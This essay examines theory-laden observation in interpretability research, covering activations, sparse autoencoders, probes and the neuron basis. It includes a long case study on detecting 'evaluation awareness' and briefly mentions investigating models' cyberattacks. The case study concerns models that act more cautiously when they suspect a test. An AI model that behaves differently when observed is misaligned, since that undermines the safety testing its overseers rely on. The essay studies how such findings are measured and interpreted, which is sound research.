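# Theory-laden observation in interpretability findings about model internals

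## How researchers read a model's internals, and the choices they make

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its findings are often short statements about meaning, for example that a certain part of the network responds to legal language or to signs that someone is testing the model. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when producing or describing it relies on theoretical assumptions. Interpretability findings are obvious candidates because researchers have to choose which parts of the network to examine and which tool to use, and then how to put the result into words.

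Companies now rely on such findings when a model misbehaves. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigates unwanted behaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If a company answers that question from the model's internals, it matters whether another researcher using a different tool would reach the same answer.

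### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called an activation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) prints a sentence's vector beside its syntax tree. A reader can easily find the verb in the tree, but nothing in the vector's 49 decimals shows where the verb is represented, or whether it has a place of its own. Activations in large language models have thousands of entries.

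A neuron is one unit in a network's hidden layer, and it outputs a single number. In language models, the word usually refers to the hidden units of the MLP layers, which process each token separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. Each of these neurons has one fixed vector. The network multiplies that vector by the neuron's output and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The input therefore determines the size and sign of the neuron's contribution, but not the line it lies along.

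A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and a researcher can measure how far any activation extends along it. It need not line up with any neuron. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the common assumption that a network adds up one vector per concept. If [2.0, −0.3] stands for "dogs" and [0.6, 1.8] for "jump", then "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Measured in units of the two concept vectors, the same point has the coordinates 1 and 1. A basis is the set of directions a researcher uses to write out an activation. The original axes and the concept vectors are two different bases, and both describe this point exactly.

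But someone who had only the numbers [2.6, 1.5] could not tell that they came from dogs and jumping, because the vectors [1.0, 1.0] and [1.6, 0.5] add up to the same total, as do endless other pairs. So a researcher can copy every number in an activation exactly and still not know what it means. Collecting many activations narrows the options, but only if the researcher also assumes something about the parts, for instance that only a few are present at a time.

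Researchers call the parts they hope to find "features", but they use the word in two ways. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to an internal component, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. In the second sense, a feature is what researchers suppose the neuron or direction represents. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature.

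Interpretability researchers have unusual access to what they study compared with other empirical scientists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers know a network's parameters and architecture completely, measure without error, and can repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any number inside the network. But they can't directly observe the variables that would explain the network's behaviour. They have to posit features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles, and then look for evidence of them.

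In a 2022 note, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. The network's parameters correspond to the program's binary code, its activations to the program's memory, and its neurons or directions to variables. Unlike an ordinary program, a trained network never had source code in which a programmer named the variables.

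### One finding from start to finish

An invented example shows how a researcher gets from a model's activations to a claim about what they mean. She is checking a model before its release and notices that it answers risky requests more cautiously when the prompt looks staged. She suspects that the model represents something like "the user is testing me". If so, her other results are in doubt, because safety testing relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines that assumption. She writes a hundred prompts that read like tests and a hundred that read like everyday requests, runs the model on all of them and stores the activations.

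A model produces too many activations to study them all, so a researcher might take only those at layer 20 of 40, for the last token of each prompt. The choice of layer and token can affect the result. Heidari and colleagues tested whether activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models with public parameters. In Nemotron3-49B, activations at the last token separated them in the earliest layers and hardly at all after that. When the researchers averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated the prompts too.

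Next she chooses a basis, which settles what can count as one unit and therefore what sort of thing she can find. She could go through the model neuron by neuron, but she decides against it. Most current tools do not work that way, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, though Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now thinks the field misread this case.

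She gets other directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a direction but no name. Its strength depends on the input and is usually zero.

She must set the dictionary's size before training, and picks 16,000 latents. That number limits how finely the SAE can divide up what the activations contain, and a property without its own latent will not appear in her search as a single item. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such gaps can be unpredictable. She ranks the latents by how much more strongly they respond to her test prompts than to the everyday ones, and latent 8,102 ranks first.

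She also trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property off activations. Unlike an SAE, which learns from activations alone, a probe learns from examples she has already sorted, here into "test" and "not a test". Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, describes the simplest method, which is to average the activations over prompts that announce a test and subtract the average over ordinary prompts to get a direction. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced "a real user" and the other "an AI evaluator". Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, got their best results from a probe built on the question "Are you in test? Yes/No".

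All of these are linear probes, each defined by one direction and a cut-off point along it. Training picks a probe from a family of functions called the probe class, which determines the form a property must take for the probe to detect it. The researcher also chooses a linear probe, and it sorts 93 out of 100 new prompts correctly.

The researcher reads the twenty prompts that activate latent 8,102 most strongly, sees trick questions and staged emergencies, and labels it "the user is testing me". A label is the wording someone attaches to a neuron, latent or direction to state what it represents. "Contrived scenario" or "exam question" might have suited the same twenty prompts, so her choice of wording determines which description her readers take away.

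In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a probe meant to detect evaluation was more accurately described as detecting benchmark format. Devbunova trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish standard benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which is a common way to build an "evaluation" probe. When a language model rewrote everyday messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe classed 94.5% of them as evaluation. It classed none of the conversational test items as evaluation, though these only roughly approximated real tests in conversational form. A more formal tone alone made almost no difference.

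After recording and sorting activations, the researcher can intervene by deliberately changing an activation to see what the model then does. McCoy and colleagues, for example, took the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited it to move "clever" to the object of the sentence. The network then behaved as if its input had been about a clever lawyer. When the researcher adds the direction of latent 8,102 to the activations for everyday requests, the model's answers become more cautious.

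A researcher reports that, at layer 20, the model represents that the user is testing it. She lists the dictionary size and the type of probe in her methods section but not in the claim itself, which is what other people will repeat.

### Two questions about the finding

If a researcher had made different choices, her report could have changed, but some changes would be harmless. For example, the coordinates [2.6, 1.5] and [1, 1] can describe the same point in different coordinate systems. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose, so two researchers with different purposes could divide the same network differently and both do good work.

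A researcher's choices can also reverse a conclusion. Noël scored how well directions for "evaluation" separated test prompts from deployment prompts in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and asked whether the score rises with size. Noël kept the models, method and task text the same and varied only the framing around the tasks. The correlation between score and model size was +0.94 with one pair of framings, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

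Each pair of framings gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items, and both positive and negative slopes appeared again in two further series of models. This makes chance a less likely explanation, though four models are few for a correlation. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and Noël's range includes the results of both sides. Readers could not have traced the disagreement to the prompts from the published scores alone.

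The researcher also has to ask whether her finding adds anything to what she already knew from the model's behaviour, which was that it was more cautious with staged prompts. A model computes its output from its activations, so if its behaviour differed, its activations had to differ somewhere too. They would have differed even if its behaviour had not, because the prompts contain different words. She was therefore almost certain to find some difference. She would learn more from a test that could fail, such as whether the strength of latent 8,102 also predicts which new prompts the model treats cautiously when all of them look equally realistic.

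Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in ordinary prose and a second copy rebuilds the activation from that description. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness (the model suspecting that it is being tested) 16% of the time, although the model's output never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. In real conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data, it was under 1%.

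This seems to go beyond anything in the output. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check it against, because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. When they graded the descriptions, they had most difficulty separating those that referred to a test from those that only described the format of the task. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, signs of awareness became rarer. This would be expected if the method picks up a belief about being tested, but also if it picks up only how artificial the text looks.

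Heidari and colleagues compared internal readings with output. At the best layer, their directions separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the prompts with the most test-like readings were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign. For most of the models, a random direction predicted these signs about as well. The models may represent something that they rarely put into words, or the directions may track something other than what they are labelled as tracking. The researchers also pushed activations along these directions in four of the models, and in three of them a push towards the "evaluation" side increased mentions of being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to about 0.7 points in Olmo3-7B and 0.2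 in Olmo3-32B. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, even though its reading on a given prompt is a poor predictor of whether the model will mention one.

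## What it means for an observation to be theory-laden

When a direction in a model's activations separates test prompts from ordinary ones, researchers can agree on the numbers and still disagree about what they have found. Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this problem for decades, asking how evidence can test theory when scientists need theory to produce and describe that evidence.

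### Origins of the idea

In the first half of the twentieth century, the logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted to ground knowledge in experience and logic, tried to keep observation separate from theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), they wanted reports that anyone could check, such as the position of a pointer on a dial. They also had political reasons. Nazi ideologues held that Jews and "Aryans" think differently and that Einstein's physics was therefore unsuitable for German students. The logical empiricists answered that evidence bears on a theory in the same way no matter who examines it.

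The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out a difficulty that Votsis sums up in *Making contact with observations* as "theories cannot be tested in isolation". A theory predicts a reading only in combination with other assumptions, for example about how the instrument works. If the prediction fails, we can't work out by logic alone whether the theory or one of the other assumptions is wrong.

The term "theory-laden" comes from Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). Hanson imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the sun rise. Kepler believed that the Earth moves around the sun, and Brahe that the sun moves around the Earth. Hanson argued that in one sense they don't see the same thing, because "observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x". Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, objects that Hanson conflates two meanings of "see". Both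 men receive the same light but conceive of it differently, which is as ordinary as one of two passers-by recognising a house as a childhood home.

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made the idea famous. Kuhn argued that scientists work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and standards, and that a change of paradigm changes what they see. He drew on an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. People reported a normal card at first and described the trick card correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn also denied that supporters of rival paradigms have a neutral language in which to compare their theories.

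Paul Feyerabend went further and held that observation sentences get their meaning from theories, so that "mass", for example, means one thing in Newton's physics and another in Einstein's. On his view, two theories that differ deeply enough share no observation sentences. In that case, as he wrote in 1965, "each theory will possess its own experience", and scientists cannot choose between them by experiment.

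### Four ways theory enters an observation

Theory can affect what a scientist perceives. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington studied how drops of liquid splash on a hard surface. He lit each splash with a flash, then drew the image that remained in his eye. The drawings he relied on showed symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that the splashes were irregular. He went back to his drawings and found that some of them also showed irregular splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents. His belief in an ideal splash changed which drawings he took seriously, and it may also have changed what he saw.

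A theory can also affect what an observer pays attention to. Kuhn compared Galileo with a follower of Aristotle, both watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian thinks of the stone as falling towards its natural place while the string holds it back, so he measures its weight, the height to which someone raised it and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo thinks of it as moving along part of a circle, so he measures the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Both measure correctly, but they record different quantities. The comparison is a thought experiment, since there are no records of Aristotelians making these measurements.

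Scientists can sometimes correct an oversight later if the original records have been kept. In 1978 the astronomer James Christy noticed a fuzzy patch on photographs of Pluto. He then found it on older photographs, many of which he had previously examined carefully to calculate Pluto's orbit. The patch turned out to be a moon. Brewer and Lambert use this case in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* to show how theory guides attention.

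The words of a report can also depend on theory. A doctor who examines a feverish patient might write "red spots", "measles symptoms" or "measles". All three could describe the same skin, but they commit her to different amounts of medical theory. Which she may write depends on her profession's rules for applying the word "measles". Scientists revise such rules as they learn more, so an old report of measles may need reinterpreting even if the doctor described the spots accurately.

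Finally, scientists rely on theory when they trust an instrument. Someone who takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer sees only the height of a column of mercury. To turn this into a temperature, she has to assume that mercury expands predictably with heat and that the thermometer has reached the same temperature as the patient. She may never have thought about either assumption, but if either is false, her reading does not support her conclusion.

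### The sceptical argument

These examples could suggest that scientists only need to be careful. A sceptic draws a stronger conclusion, in three steps:

1. A result counts for or against a theory only with the help of theoretical assumptions.
2. Those assumptions may include the theory under test.
3. If a test assumes a theory, its result cannot count against that theory.

It follows that, whenever the assumptions do include the theory under test, the evidence cannot test it.

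The first premise is hard to deny. A number in a notebook isn't evidence about a patient until someone assumes that it is a temperature reading. The second premise describes real cases. For example, physicists interpret gravitational waves using models based on general relativity, the theory they also want to test. If Feyerabend's view is correct, the problem is worse, because scientists could not avoid it by looking for evidence that rival theories describe in the same way. Duhem's point also lets a theory's defenders blame an unwelcome result on the instrument.

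Scientists are sometimes right to discount an observation that conflicts with what they already believe. In *Theory Dependence and Observation*, Siegel and Silins describe a student who repeats a famous experiment and gets the wrong speed of light. The sensible response is to check the student's work before revising the accepted value. But someone who sees a black swan should give up the belief that all swans are white rather than doubt that the bird is a swan. Siegel and Silins regard the general question of when scientists should discount an observation as open.

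### Is perception insulated from belief?

One reply is that theory influences perception less than Kuhn and Hanson thought. The philosopher Paul Churchland had taken their side in a 1979 book, arguing that people could learn to perceive the world in terms of modern physics. At sunset, children brought up this way would observe the incoming sunlight shift towards longer wavelengths rather than see the sky redden.

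Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, answered with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with outward-opening fins at its ends looks longer than a line of the same length with arrowheads. According to a common explanation, the visual system treats the figures as corners of three-dimensional objects, one nearer and one further away, and adjusts their apparent lengths. So perception does draw on background assumptions, but people who have measured the lines and know they are equal still see them as unequal.

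Fodor concluded that perception involves inference but draws on only a limited stock of information, not on everything a person believes. Two physicists with opposing theories can therefore see the same thing, provided that the disputed theories lie outside that stock. This would help explain how scientists so often notice that an experiment has gone against a theory they like.

Fodor conceded that his argument covers how things look, but that people use everything they know when they decide what to believe. He also accepted that scientists usually mean something else by "observation". They say they observe reaction times because they take the clock for granted, and they stop saying so if they suspect the clock is broken. His reply therefore does little to settle whether an instrument can be trusted.

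Churchland replied to Fodor in 1988, and the psychological evidence does not fully support either of them. Brewer and Lambert think that Fodor is right about illusions but wrong that theory cannot influence perception. In one experiment they describe, first-year students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall, and those who expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it did. Siegel and Silins would ask for more evidence, because expectation may have changed the students' judgement without changing how the balls looked.

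In all the experiments that Brewer and Lambert cite as evidence that beliefs affect perception, the stimulus was ambiguous or degraded, or the judgement was difficult. They doubt that a scientist's beliefs could override the sight of a needle pointing to 10 on a clear scale. Even when an observation is difficult, observers can fail to see what they expect. Before Venus passed in front of the sun in 1874, astronomers trained on models to see the planet's image stretch into a "black drop", but most of them did not see it during the actual event.

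### Evidence that rivals can share

Chemists with incompatible theories shared their measurements, which they could not have done if Feyerabend were right. Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that it combines a material with oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test an unknown gas by running a sample into an upside-down tube of water, noting the water level, adding nitric oxide and noting the level again. Priestley thought the change in level showed how much phlogiston the gas contained, and Lavoisier eventually took it to show the amount of free oxygen. But Lavoisier reported the same water levels as Priestley, even after he had given up phlogiston.

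Norton calls this kind of move "winding back". When a description favours one of two rival theories, scientists go back to an earlier stage of the measurement that they can describe without either theory's terms. An example comes from Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of the speed of light in moving water. In still water, light travels at *c*/*n*, where *c* is its speed in empty space and *n* is the refractive index of water. Fizeau found that when the water flows at speed *v* in the direction of the light, the light gains only *v*(1 − 1/*n*²), or about 44% of the water's speed.

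Fizeau explained this by supposing that water partly drags along the ether, the medium that most physicists then thought carried light. Einstein's special relativity gives the same figure without any ether. Supporters of either theory could use the result because none of the measurements depended on the ether. Fizeau could get the refractive index from the bending of light, the speed of the water from the volume delivered in a given time, and the speed of the light from shifts in an interference pattern.

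Such results are neutral between two theories but still depend on theory. Fizeau's result relies on a good deal of optics that both sides accepted. Norton acknowledges that winding back also requires adequate records. The neutral description usually answers a smaller question, too. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about the height of the water, but they wanted to know what the gas contained.

### Data and phenomena

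Scientists who agree on the readings must still infer from them the fact they want to establish. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) argued that philosophers had overlooked this inference by concentrating on perception. They distinguished data, such as individual thermometer readings, from phenomena, such as the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C.

An experimenter infers the melting point of lead from many thermometer readings, which differ slightly because of impurities in the sample, the position of the thermometer and other small influences. If these errors are independent, similar in size, additive and as likely to be positive as negative, the average of the readings is a good estimate of the true value. The standard error, the spread of the readings divided by the square root of their number, indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be. A theory of molecular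 structure may explain why lead melts near 327 °C, but it can't explain the individual readings.

On this view, the inference from the thermometer readings to lead's melting point has to be reliable, which depends on the assumptions about error. It matters little whether the experimenter "really sees" lead melt at 327 °C or only a column of mercury beside a mark. Votsis replies that Bogen and Woodward have forgotten Duhem, because a theory does entail and predict data when combined with enough additional assumptions. Votsis gives lead's melting point as one example. On either account, scientists need assumptions to connect the theory with the readings, and they have to check those assumptions case by case.

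### When an assumption does harm

The sceptic's third premise is the weakest. James Woodward showed why in a 2011 passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about Robert Millikan's oil drop experiment. In the early twentieth century, Millikan watched tiny charged oil drops move in an electric field and calculated the charge on each. He assumed that electric charge comes in fixed units and that all electrons carry the same charge. These assumptions motivated his measurements and gave him words to describe them, but they did not guarantee that the measurements would fit. Millikan could have found charges of every size, with no common unit.

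Woodward's example supports the criterion that an assumption does harm when, and only when, it guarantees the result. If Millikan had rounded every measured charge to the nearest multiple of his preferred unit, for example, he would have reported multiples of that unit regardless of the actual charges on the drops.

Bayes' rule shows why a guaranteed result provides no evidence. A result *E* multiplies the odds of a hypothesis *H* by P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*), the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the method produces *E* in either case, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. If *E* is certain when *H* is true but still 95% likely when *H* is false, the odds rise by only about 5%.

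Researchers' choices can guarantee a result even when their apparatus could show the opposite. Millikan's notebooks show that on 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop. He then calculated its charge, found that it disagreed with his other values and wrote "Won't work". He published neither the result nor a reason for leaving it out. An experimenter who dropped every such result would be certain to find agreement. Similarly, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson described how survey researchers who assume that divorce is harmful might ask divorced people only about its bad effects, and so have no chance of learning that some were better off.

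It can also help to repeat a calculation with the assumption reversed. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by comparing light travelling along two perpendicular arms of an instrument, but they found no sign of this motion. Defenders of the ether later proposed that objects contract in the direction of motion, which would hide the effect. Michelson had assumed that the arms did not contract. The philosopher Ronald Laymon showed that Michelson could equally have assumed contraction when determining their length, because the difference was too small to affect the result.

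Meeting Woodward's criterion doesn't make an assumption true. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can still show that one patient is hotter than another, even though both readings are wrong. Scientists can use the criterion to detect circular tests, but they need other checks, such as comparison with a second instrument, to find ordinary errors.

### What carries over to interpretability

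Visual perception barely matters in interpretability. A computer records activations as exact numbers, and nobody recognises a concept by looking at them. Brain scans are similar. Researchers look at the colours in the finished image, but whether the image shows brain activity depends on the physics of the scanner and a long series of calculations.

People read text when they label a latent, and their expectations can influence how they interpret it. Brewer and Lambert describe an experiment in which music students tended to take an ambiguous passage to be about a rehearsal, while other students took it to be about a card game. Both groups could see the words clearly, so the difference came from how they interpreted them.

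Attention matters more. A researcher who records only the last token at layer 20 is like the Aristotelian who never times a pendulum's swing. She can correct the omission more easily than Christy could, because she doesn't need old photographs. Once she suspects that something is there, she can run the model again on the same prompts and record the layers she left out.

Interpretability has nearly the same problem of wording. Devbunova's probe separated benchmark-style text from chat, and researchers could accept that result, as Priestley and Lavoisier could accept a neutral description, while disagreeing about whether the model recognises tests. "Benchmark format" corresponds to the red spots and "evaluation awareness" to measles. But a company can't learn from the neutral description whether its model behaves differently when it believes that someone is testing it.

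Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena also applies here: activations are data, and the claim that a model represents being tested is about a phenomenon. Readings of lead's melting point scatter because of many small errors, which averaging can largely cancel. Interpretability results, however, vary because researchers choose different prompts, and nothing ensures that these differences cancel. Noël's correlations changed sign with the framing of the prompts, so averaging over a few framings would not necessarily reveal a true value.

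The most serious problem comes from trusting the instrument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anyone who uses an SAE already accepts the theory that features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at a time, and linear, meaning each corresponds to a direction. Researchers still call SAE training "unsupervised" because nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, and this can make its latents seem like the model's own categories.

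Particular SAE designs add further assumptions. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero when its strength falls below a learned threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that both designs assume that a feature is rarely weak and important at the same time. Either design could therefore discard a weak feature that the model relies on.

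Researchers cannot avoid theory-ladenness by finding a method without assumptions. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) criticises the hope that machine learning could draw conclusions from data without theory, and cites the "no free lunch" theorems. These show that, averaged over all possible learning problems with equal weight, no learning algorithm does better than any other, so an algorithm can do well only on problems that suit its assumptions. Andrews warns that researchers who think their method is free of theory may mistake their starting assumptions for discoveries.

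Woodward's criterion shows where this could happen with an SAE. A TopK SAE with a limit of 50 describes every activation using at most 50 directions, even if the model stores information quite differently. The sparse description alone therefore can't show that the model's features are sparse or linear. Other results could still contradict the researcher's expectations. The SAE might reconstruct the activations badly, or the latent she labelled "the user is testing me" might activate just as strongly on ordinary requests.

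## The choice of basis: neurons or other directions

The assumption that features are directions does not specify which directions matter. A researcher can write an activation in infinitely many bases, and the neuron basis is only one of them. Whether it deserves special treatment depends partly on the network's mathematics and partly on what the researcher counts as a single concept.

### Where the network restricts the choice

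Suppose two neurons output 3 and 1, so that the activation is (3, 1). If a researcher turns both axes 45 degrees anticlockwise, the coordinates become (3 + 1)/√2, or about 2.83, and (1 − 3)/√2, or about −1.41. The activation hasn't changed, and turning the axes back recovers the old coordinates.

Suppose also that the network's next step is a linear readout, a sum with fixed weights, such as twice the first coordinate plus the second. In the original basis this gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If she also rotates the weights, they change from (2, 1) to about (2.12, −0.71), and the sum 2.83 × 2.12 + (−1.41) × (−0.71) is still 7. A network built only from such steps would behave identically in either basis, so no experiment on its behaviour could show that one of them was correct.

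But networks also contain nonlinear steps. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others alone. If the network applies ReLU to (3, 1), nothing changes. If it applies ReLU to the rotated coordinates (2.83, −1.41), the result is (2.83, 0), which becomes (2, 2) when she turns the axes back. The readout would then give 6 instead of 7. So a network that applied ReLU along the rotated axes would compute a different function. She can still reorder the neurons or measure one in larger units, because ReLU works the same way after either change.

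ReLU and similar functions act on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. Other parts of a network may have no privileged basis. For example, the layers of a language model read from and write to the residual stream largely through linear steps, so the stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but they often don't.

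Researchers have tested whether neurons are more meaningful than other directions in activation space. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that they are not. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated a single neuron had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke, but so did the images whose activations extended furthest along a random direction.

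*Network Dissection* (2017) used a count instead of this visual impression. The experiment rotated the activations in one layer of AlexNet, an image network, by increasing amounts and counted how many different visual concepts matched a single axis. The count would fall if training had lined concepts up with neurons, and would stay the same if meaningful directions were everywhere. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant fall in both networks tested.

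Later experiments changed the activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotation made an ordinary ResNet-50, another image network, less interpretable. Rotation did not reduce interpretability in a version with no activation function at the point of measurement, though far fewer of that version's units matched a concept. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) used new activation functions that privileged other axes, and the activations clustered around those axes instead. These results are good evidence that the neurons' special status comes from the activation function and not just from researchers' habit of looking at neurons.

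These results also explain why the 2013 comparison was a poor test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a 2021 finding that random directions have coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained neurons do. Recognising a theme in a direction's top examples is therefore little evidence that the network uses that direction.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found a similar contrast inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the model's internal units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked units and set all the others to their average values. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

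One study analyzed the same MLP layers of the same model using two kinds of unit. The first was neurons, which are the inputs to a layer's last linear step. The second was coordinates of the layer's output, which has no privileged basis. Preserving the model's preference equally well required about 100 times as many output coordinates as neurons. Someone who had examined only the outputs would therefore have concluded that the computation was far more spread out than it looks in the neurons.

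### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network stores features as overlapping directions, which lets it hold more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could hold three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −0.5. A ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero, leaving only the first feature.

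But if the first two features are present together, they partly cancel and each measures only 0.5, so the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron outputs 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third, so someone who studied it alone would see it react to two unrelated things.

A neuron can be polysemantic without such crowding. If a network stores two features along the two axes of the 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both features even though they are orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes this point and adds that polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Nobody has measured how much crowding and rotation each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. Superposition is therefore one theory of why a neuron is polysemantic, a term that only describes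 what the neuron responds to.

In 2023 the theory seemed to fit the evidence well. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, studied a small one-layer language model. The model's median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. They concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The same year, an OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field moved on to SAEs and other learned dictionaries.

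### The same neurons under another theory

Cammarata started the OpenAI project and, with Olah, found the circuit that introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. In this circuit, in the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in an unused combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. In October 2026 Cammarata withdrew this interpretation because no later neuron reads the combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

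Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that the field had since adopted, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have had neurons that responded to unrelated things.

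Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for language models, based on Qwen3-32B. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive output and one for negative. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that pick up neighbouring meanings during training. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

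Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, someone who sees only the final state of the "iy" neuron could reasonably list a spelling pattern and a phrase about home repairs as two unrelated concepts, while someone who watched the neuron develop would see them as parts of a single chain.

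Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

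To define a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped its activations by these connections rather than mainly by the texts that activate it. Most neurons had only one group, or had one with a much larger causal effect than the others. Written descriptions of the neurons were also 95% accurate at predicting which passages would activate them, although the comparison passages were random text. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

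Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes computer security with the Bible, but it has the same effect on the output both times, making the token "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

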